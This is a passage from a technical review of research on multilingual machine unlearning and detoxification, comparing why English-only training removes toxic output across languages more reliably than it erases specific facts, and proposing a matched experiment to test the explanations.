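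The generated answers show a similar pattern. After English-only unlearning, 55% of answers about the forgotten authors revealed the fact in full, averaged over the nine models. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish answers from 3% to 17%.

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in a larger model. They trained Aya Expanse 8B on TOFU in ten languages, then had it forget two authors in one language at a time. Forgetting stayed mostly within that language, but some spread between pairs such as English and French. Of the kinds of language similarity they compared, similar syntax best predicted how far forgetting would spread. A second experiment concerned stereotypes about nationalities, which are harmful but not hazardous in WMDP's sense.

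When forgetting spread from one language to another, the model also tended to lose some of what it knew in the second language about authors it was not meant to forget. On general web text, English unlearning raised perplexity by an average of 0.55, the smallest increase for any unlearning language tested. Its largest effect was on Indonesian text, where perplexity rose by 0.71. Farsi unlearning raised perplexity by 1.44.

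The contrast with Lu and Koehn's 94% makes sense because their successful case involved knowledge that had reached other languages only through English. If a model was also trained on a fact in Hindi or Arabic, English-only unlearning may miss any part of it that only those languages activate.

### Replies in the wrong language

A model can also appear to forget a fact because it gives the answer in an unexpected language. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people with personal details such as a birthday, employer and religion. They trained Qwen2-7B and Llama 2 7B on questions about these people in English, Chinese, German, Korean and Russian until both models answered almost perfectly. They then applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, using only English data.

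Qwen2 gave exactly correct answers 0% of the time in English, German, Korean and Russian when asked about people it was supposed to forget. This may not reflect selective forgetting, because its scores for people it was supposed to remember also fell to between 0% and 1% in those languages. In Chinese, it scored 64% for people it was supposed to forget and 86% for people it was supposed to remember.

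The model had switched to replying mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, and some of these replies indicated that it had retained the facts. If the correct answer is "She has a master's degree" and the model writes the same sentence in Chinese, both exact matching and a score based on shared words give it zero, because the two sentences have no words in common.

Hwang and colleagues split each reply into short overlapping fragments and measured the share that were not in the language of the question. For Qwen2, this share was 100% after English, German and Russian questions and 96% after Korean ones. For Llama 2, it was below 1% in every language. Llama 2 also forgot much less: 36% of its English answers and 57% to 64% of its answers in the other languages were still exactly right.

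Low scores on the retain set are a useful warning of language switching, since successful unlearning should leave those answers intact.

Other measures vary in how well they handle replies in another language. GPT-4, which judged the fake news answers, could recognise a false claim in another language, and the language-inference model used by Xiang and colleagues can also compare meaning across languages. The probability of a fixed answer is less reliable, because if a model now tends to reply in Chinese, the English answer becomes less probable even if the model retains the fact. This could have affected the probabilities reported by both Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues and Skow and colleagues. In the generated answers, however, Skow and colleagues counted a disclosed fact in any language, so their 55% does not have this problem.

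Testing each language separately can also miss facts that a model forgets in one language but still knows in another. To measure this, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed a persistence score in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, defined as the share of facts forgotten in one language that the model still answers correctly in another. If a model forgets 40 facts in English but can still give 10 of them in Spanish, the score is 25%.

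### How much depends on the method

Skow and colleagues compared three methods in a larger experiment. They trained each of three models on TOFU in one of 27 languages at a time, then applied unlearning in the same language. They tested the models in up to 174 combinations of language and script. The table gives the average percentage of access removed. It shows how the methods differ, but it covers all 27 languages, so it is not a test of English-only unlearning.

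| Method | Question and answer in the training language | Only the question translated | Question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 |

All three methods worked almost perfectly in the training language. RMU transferred least when both the question and the answer were in another language, which is worrying because its developers designed it to remove hazardous knowledge. However, the test only tried RMU on the eighth layer of each model, and it might transfer better with a different layer. Skow and colleagues looked for the language in which each of 70 models had the most access to the knowledge left after RMU. It was Russian in 27 models and English in 10.

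Gradient difference had the highest average score, at above 100%. A score above 100% means that the correct answer became less probable than in a model that had never learned the fact, which does not show better forgetting. Even a model that has to guess should sometimes be right, so an unusually low probability may point to general damage. Results also differed widely between languages. In the worst language for each model, an average of 26% of the access remained.

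Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, by contrast, found much the same pattern of transfer between languages for all three methods they compared, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. They tested gradient difference, NPO, and a version of gradient difference with an added penalty for drift, but not RMU. Both findings can hold if the method affects how much a model forgets, while the relationship between the languages affects where the forgetting spreads.

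Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the TOFU benchmark into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish. They found that gradient ascent, gradient difference and several other methods did not produce statistically significant forgetting even when both unlearning and testing were in English. These methods' poor results in Spanish are therefore little evidence about transfer between languages.

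The exception was UNLEARN, which removes part of the model's weights directly. It looks for directions in the weights that encode the forget set but not other tasks, and then removes the component along them. For a weight vector $w$ and a single direction $d$ of length 1, this would be

$$w' = w - (w \cdot d)\,d$$

Removing the direction $d$ = (1, 0) from $w$ = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the removed direction encodes a fact for both English and Spanish, the fact should become harder to retrieve in both. UNLEARN was the only method that produced statistically significant forgetting across languages, and it usually transferred better from English to other languages than from other languages to English. Results were also better in newer models, for example in Llama 4 than in Llama 3.

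Lizzo and Heck tested their own method, UNLEARN, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Their description of the success measure also makes their scores harder to interpret. TOFU uses a statistical test in which a high value means that the unlearned model can't be distinguished from one trained without the forget set. Lizzo and Heck write that they compared the unlearned model with the original model, in which case a high value would mean that nothing had changed. This is probably a slip in the wording.

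### Questions, answers and scripts

A user can ask in one language and request the answer in another. Skow and colleagues report that fine-tuning on new facts in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when they translated only the question, and by 0.09 when they translated both the question and the answer. Models can therefore process a question about a new fact in many languages, but they are worse at stating the fact in a language other than the one used for fine-tuning.

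Suppose a model learned about a person in Russian and then went through English unlearning. If it fails when asked to answer an English question in English, the tester might conclude that the fact is gone. Asking in English but requesting a reply in Russian would test the unlearning more rigorously, because the model would only have to understand English, not express the fact in it. The gains that Xiang and colleagues found before unlearning suggest that such requests can make a large difference.

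Unlearning can fail to carry over even between two scripts of the same language. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. For one question about an author's main genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari. The same thing happened in the other direction, when they unlearned with Devanagari questions and tested with Latin ones. Since the words and their meaning were the same, the training had mostly suppressed the answer for one way of writing the question.

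Lizzo and Heck found that English unlearning worked better on Hindi in Latin letters than in Devanagari. This fits the results for Turkish and German, but shared spelling is only part of the explanation, because English unlearning also affected facts learned in Russian, which is written in a different alphabet. Wording also made a difference within English. After unlearning, one model still gave the right name with a probability of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is".

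### Choosing more languages

The effect of adding languages to the forget set depends on which languages are added. Lu and Koehn added 20 languages, which did not include English or the language of the fake information, and forgetting didn't spread beyond those 20. When Lizzo and Heck trained on all but one of their languages, forgetting in the omitted language was always better than after training on a single language.

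In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on information about invented people in four languages, applied unlearning in the same four, and tested the models in languages used in neither step. LingTea, a method designed for multilingual unlearning, generally did better than three standard methods, and its advantage was larger in the languages left out of training. After unlearning, models sometimes mixed several languages in their replies, which again made the results harder to score.

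Skow and colleagues looked for the best three languages out of six. Their selection method, COVER, first measures how well the model matches translated sentences. Let $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ be the similarity between the model's internal states for sentence $i$ in language $s$ and sentence $j$ in language $t$. The margin between the two languages is the average, over $n$ harmless sentences, of

$$a_{s,t}(i,i) - \max_{j \neq i} a_{s,t}(i,j)$$

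This is close to the sentence retrieval test that Li and colleagues used to predict detoxification. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.60 to its translation and its highest similarity to any other sentence is 0.30, its margin is 0.30. A negative margin means retrieval would return the wrong sentence.

A simple version of the method scores each language left out of the forget set by its highest margin with any language in the set. If Hindi has margins of 0.10 with English, 0.15 with Arabic and 0.05 with Swahili, its score for a set of those three is 0.15. The method then picks the set with the highest average score across the languages left out. COVER adds a ranking model trained on the results of earlier unlearning runs, but it needs no translated forget texts to choose languages for a new request.

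In tests on new groups of TOFU authors, COVER's sets left 7.8% to 27.3% less access in the other three languages than the average set did. For Tiny Aya and Qwen3, COVER made the same choices as the simple version, so the added ranking model didn't help. In one of two tests with Llama, reusing the best set from an earlier request worked much better than COVER. On news documents with human translations, COVER's improvement was at most 6.1%.

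The languages that work best alone often don't make up the best set. English was usually the strongest single choice, but for two of the three models trained on the most varied scripts, the best set of three in the first run was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. A language that has little effect on its own may still affect some languages that English does not.

Unlearning in three languages still did not produce complete forgetting. Averaged over five training runs, the best set of three languages for each model left 20% to 46% of the access to the knowledge in the other languages, and the worst set left 30% to 66%.

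More forgetting in other languages can also do unwanted damage. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this with real events from after the release of Llama 3.1, such as the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics. They trained the model on questions about these events in ten languages, then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time. They paired each event to be forgotten with a similar one to be remembered, so a model might have to forget Hurricane Helene but still know about Hurricane Milton.

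Forgetting was incomplete when the model was supposed to forget an event in all languages, and it spread to other languages when the model was supposed to forget the event in only one. Shao and colleagues present single-language forgetting as a test of control, not as a realistic request to delete data. Some models also kept nearly all their general ability but lost much of what they knew about similar events. A normal exam score in Hindi would therefore not show that English unlearning had left related Hindi knowledge intact.

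## Why suppressing toxic text and erasing knowledge transfer differently

The training method alone cannot explain why English-only tuning reduces insults in other languages more reliably than it removes facts, because researchers have used DPO for both. Li, Yong and Bach used it to make models less toxic, with harmless continuations as the preferred responses. Xiang and colleagues used it to make Qwen2.5-7B forget two invented authors, with versions of "I don't know" as the preferred responses. English pairs reduced toxicity across 17 languages but removed little or nothing that Qwen had learned about the authors in Russian or Chinese. Transfer followed a similar pattern when Xiang and colleagues used gradient ascent or NPO instead of DPO.

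Several other differences could matter. Toxicity is a broader category than a single fact. A model can avoid abuse just by suppressing it, but unlearning is complete only if the fact can't be retrieved in any language. Tests of unlearning are also often stricter than tests of detoxification. Finally, the models learned to write insults during pretraining, but learned the invented facts in a short fine-tuning run.

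### Suppression and erasure

Suppression stops a model from expressing something it still encodes, whereas erasure removes the encoding. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Australia, but names Canberra when asked where the Australian parliament meets. Its training has suppressed one answer without erasing the fact. Suppression is enough for detoxification. DPO made GPT-2 much less toxic without removing its ability to write toxic text.

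The difference between suppression and erasure explains why unlearning is harder to complete, but it does not explain weak transfer well. The tests in Russian and Chinese checked only whether the model still gave the right answer. A model could have passed them by suppressing the answer without erasing the knowledge, for example after being trained to say "I don't know". The suppression worked on English questions about facts learned in English, but it did not carry over to Chinese questions about facts learned in Chinese.

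### How strict the tests are

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) distinguish between a model that appears to have forgotten information on a particular test and one from which nobody can recover it using a specified set of methods. They propose three levels of testing. The easiest uses the original questions, the next changes their wording, language or script but keeps the meaning, and the hardest adds deliberate attempts to recover the information.

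Even in English, DPO can appear to erase knowledge on one test and fail on another. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, DPO reduced the score for facts learned in English from 93 to 3. Lizzo and Heck applied TOFU's statistical test, which a model passes if its result is above 0.1. Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 all failed after DPO, with results between $10^{-21}$ and $10^{-13}$.

The experiments used different models, and Lizzo and Heck removed 20 authors instead of two. The tests also differed, since Xiang and colleagues scored what the model wrote, while TOFU's test depends on the probabilities the model assigns to correct and incorrect answers. A model that outputs "I don't know" but still assigns the true answer a higher probability than false ones could pass Xiang and colleagues' test and fail TOFU's.

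Detoxification studies usually report how far toxicity fell, which is a more lenient standard than complete removal. Toxicity probability in Aya-23 fell by 59%, and English unlearning reduced the score for facts learned in Turkish by a similar proportion (56%), although the two measures differ. Li, Yong and Bach could reasonably call the drop in toxicity a success, but someone who had asked for personal data to be deleted would not accept a 56% reduction.

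Strictness therefore explains only part of the contrast. The relative fall was 46% for facts learned in German, 11% for Russian and zero for Chinese, and even a lenient standard would not count a fall of zero as a success. Russian and Chinese were both among the 17 languages in the toxicity experiment, and neither was among the four in which mGPT improved least.

### A broad habit and a single fact

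Detoxification can make all of a model's output less hostile, but forgetting, like refusal, has to be selective. The model must change its answers about two of the 200 authors and keep its answers about the rest. English training therefore helps in another language only if the model recognises the same person in that language.

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues give the example of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author who has won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After English unlearning, Aya Expanse named a nonexistent prize when asked about his awards in English. When asked in French, with his surname spelled "Al-Koweïtien", it named the correct prize. The different spelling may or may not be the reason, but a condition tied closely to an English name would be expected to fail in this way. It would fail more often in Russian or Chinese, where the whole name is usually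 in another script.

The number and variety of training examples may also favour detoxification. As a simplified model, suppose that each example $i$ pushes the weights in a direction $c + e_i$, where $c$ is common to all the examples and $e_i$ is specific to one. The average push over $N$ examples is

$$\bar g = c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

If the parts specific to each example are independent and similar in size, their average over N examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the 24,576 toxicity pairs, this average is about 1/157 the size of a single part, so nearly everything that remains is common to toxic text in general. For the 40 questions about two authors, it is about 1/6, so much of the training concerns details of particular questions. If languages share the common part more than the details, detoxification should transfer better than erasing knowledge. This is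 an inference from dataset size, and no experiment has tested it directly.

The closest thing to a test is a comparison within one model, Aya Expanse. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained it to forget invented authors and, in a separate experiment, to stop choosing national stereotypes. One multiple-choice question describes a wealthy person and offers South Korean, the stereotyped answer, alongside three other places and "Unknown", the answer that training rewarded. Forgetting an author in one language mostly affected that language, but English training against stereotypes substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages.

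This result favours the explanation based on breadth. Avoiding stereotypes is a general habit. Without an extra penalty, the model tended to give neutral answers even to unrelated questions, so it had evidently learned something broader than a list of stereotypes to avoid.

However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether breadth explains the result. The stereotype training ran for one pass at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while the author training ran for five passes at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Success meant choosing a different option in the stereotype experiment and giving a lower probability to the true answer in the author experiment. The model had also learned the stereotypes in pretraining but the facts about the authors in fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues warn that knowledge from these two stages may respond differently to unlearning, so the origin of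 the material might explain the result just as well as its breadth.

### Three stages in a multilingual model

Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of training act at different depths in the model. According to a widely used picture, a multilingual model processes text in three stages. Early layers handle the words and script of the input language, middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, and late layers turn that meaning into words of the output language. If this is right, the model's internal states for a Hindi and an English question about Canberra start out different, become similar in the middle layers, and separate again before the model answers.

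Xiang and colleagues attribute this picture to earlier studies, including Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Lim and colleagues (2025). It is broadly consistent with the Qwen team's finding that toxicity features overlapped most in the middle layers. Lizzo and Heck also found evidence of shared representations in the model's weights. Removing the part that a set of facts had in common across languages caused forgetting in every language, while removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

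The boundaries between the stages are less certain. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to locate the shared layers with two measures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether questions that have similar states in one language also have similar states in another. The second measure compares questions with different content:

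$$\text{LRDS} = \bar S_{\text{same language}} - \bar S_{\text{different languages}}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average cosine similarity between the states for two questions. If two unrelated Hindi questions have a similarity of 0.62, and a Hindi question and an unrelated English question have a similarity of 0.60, the LRDS is 0.02 and language makes little difference to the states. If the Hindi-English similarity is 0.30 instead, the LRDS is 0.32 and the states differ much more by language.

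Layers counted as shared if their CKA was at least average and their LRDS was below a chosen multiple of the model's minimum. These criteria selected layers 8 to 23 of 32 in Llama 3.1, 5 to 22 of 30 in BLOOM, and 19 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The Qwen range is close to the output, where language-specific processing should occur under the three-stage picture. The ranges are partly a matter of judgement, because the multiple differed between models (2.5, 4.4 and 1.5) and Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu recommend choosing it by looking at the curves.

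High CKA does not guarantee that an English change will work in Hindi, because representations in the two languages can have similar geometry without sharing directions. LRDS is sensitive to direction, but it does not compare a question with its translation. Together, the two measures make it plausible that the languages share a representation of meaning, but they do not show that any particular fact has a shared representation.

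### Late changes after unlearning

Xiang and colleagues looked for the layers that unlearning affected. Before and after unlearning, they measured the cosine similarity at each layer between the model's states at the end of the same question in two languages. The similarities before and after unlearning were almost the same through the early and middle layers and differed only in the late ones. Comparing the original and unlearned models' states for the same question gave a similar result.

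This suggests that unlearning largely preserved the shared representations and mostly changed how the model turned them into answers. About 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen2.5 and 90% in Gemma 2 was also recoverable, which indicates that unlearning suppressed the knowledge more than it erased it.

The evidence about layers is weaker than the evidence about recovery, because cosine similarity can stay high when a small but important part of the state changes. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, even though their second numbers have opposite signs. Xiang and colleagues found high similarity even for unrelated questions, and acknowledge that the measure does not show whether the model retrieves a fact.

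A second analysis, which looked for the directions in which the states varied most, gave more mixed results. For Chinese questions, the states of the original and unlearned models were clearly separated by layer 10 of 28, so unlearning did not act only near the output. However, the unlearned model's states did not return to those of a model that had never learned the facts, which is further evidence against erasure.

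If unlearning acts mostly in late layers, where languages are more separate, that could explain why English unlearning often fails in other languages. Detoxification might transfer better because it acts earlier. Most of the multilingual toxicity neurons in mGPT are in or near the middle of the network, and DPO made them less active in every language tested. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies compared detoxified and unlearned versions of the same model layer by layer. It also doesn't account for the Turkish result. Xiang and colleagues suggest that English unlearning reduced what the model could say in Turkish by disrupting representations the two languages share, but they found those representations largely intact in their layer analysis.

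### Training one layer at a time

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu tested the role of depth more directly with a system called MUTE, which changes the weights of a single layer and freezes the rest. They used high school chemistry as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and history and law as the knowledge the model should keep. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B the answers to exam questions on all these subjects in seven languages. They then applied a version of RMU in English, Spanish and Portuguese and tested the model in those languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian.

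The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Layer trained | Chemistry, held-out languages | History and law, training languages | History and law, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

Training layer 2 eliminated correct chemistry answers but ruined the model in the held-out languages. In Italian, accuracy on history and law fell from 62% to 0%. Training layer 30 had almost no effect. Training layer 9 or layer 16, both in the range that CKA and LRDS had identified, removed the correct chemistry answers in all seven languages and kept most of the other correct answers.

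The failure at layer 30 is consistent with the changes that Xiang and colleagues found in late layers. They trained the whole model, so small weight changes across many layers could add up to a visible difference near the end. With MUTE, the whole effect had to come from changing one layer.

Other results in the same study suggest that depth is less decisive. With SimNPO instead of RMU, training layer 2 also removed nearly all the chemistry, but accuracy on history and law in the held-out languages fell only to 46.5%, the same average as after training layer 9. The collapse at layer 2 therefore came from combining that layer with RMU, and early layers are not always unsuitable. In Qwen2.5, the method selected layer 19, where RMU left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%. Training layer 12, outside the selected range, reduced it to 1.6%, while average accuracy on history and law was only slightly lower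 than with layer 19 (11.7% against 13.3%).

MUTE also provides little evidence about English-only unlearning, because its training data was in three languages. Its one English-only comparison used gradient ascent on all layers. Chemistry accuracy fell from 86% to 28% in English but only from 73% to 49% on average in the other six languages. This result is also relevant to the explanation from breadth, because chemistry is a large subject, yet removing it in English worked only partly in the other languages. Breadth may help only when the examples share something a model can suppress all at once, such as hostility. The 203 chemistry questions may be closer to a long list of separate facts.

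### Whether the logit lens proves erasure

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu conclude that MUTE removes knowledge instead of suppressing it. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads a provisional answer from the model's state at an intermediate layer. For English chemistry questions, the correct answer had a probability of 23.0% before the model learned the chemistry, 29.4% afterwards, and 1.5% once they had trained layer 9 to forget it.

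The drop shows that MUTE changes the model's internal processing as well as its final output. But a model that had only lost the chemistry should return to about 23%, and this one fell far below that. Accuracy on the English chemistry questions also fell below its starting level, from 12% before the model learned them to 2% after unlearning. Unlearning therefore removed something besides the lesson, perhaps the ability to give any usable answer to a question that looks like chemistry.

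The design of RMU makes this likely. Because it scrambles the state for texts in the forget set, a reading taken after the trained layer should show little trace of the answer, whether or not the model still encodes it. MUTE also leaves the weights of the other 31 layers of Llama unchanged, so anything those layers encode about chemistry is still there, although the scrambled state may prevent the model from using it. The results are consistent with a blocked path in the middle of the network, which could suppress an answer in many languages at once without erasing it. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu report no attempt to recover the chemistry knowledge, which would have been a better test of erasure than the logit lens.

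### An experiment that could decide

Existing comparisons change the target, its origin, the amount of data and the test all at once. A matched experiment could teach one multilingual model four invented things, each in the same set of languages:

| | Broad target | Narrow target |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Insulting anyone the prompt mentions | Insulting one invented person |
| Knowledge | Facts about all authors from an invented country | Facts about one invented author |

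Researchers would then apply English-only DPO to one target at a time, using the same number of pairs and the same settings. The preferred response would be a neutral continuation for the insults and "I don't know" for the facts. For each target, they would also train a reference model that had never learned it. They would then measure the share of the learned behaviour or knowledge that remained in each language, compared with the reference model.

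If breadth explains the difference, both broad targets should weaken in Russian and Chinese much more than the narrow ones. If suppression of insults transfers better because insulting is a behaviour and not knowledge, even insults aimed at one person should fade in other languages, while facts about a whole country's authors should persist. If the difference lies mainly in the tests, all four targets should show similar transfer once researchers score them the same way.

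The benchmark by Shao and colleagues is a good template for the knowledge half. It pairs each fact to be forgotten with a fact of the same type to be kept, and has four wordings of every question in each of ten languages, including English. The behaviour half would need similar controls, such as a second invented person whom the model should keep insulting. Without them, a model that had become polite to everyone would appear to have learned to stop insulting only one person.

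Repeating the experiment with a small model that learned the same material during pretraining would show whether the material's origin matters. Measuring the change at each layer for all four targets would test whether detoxification acts earlier than unlearning. Later, harder tests could use new wordings, other scripts and attempts at recovery. They should cover the insults as well as the facts, since DPO may leave both equally recoverable.
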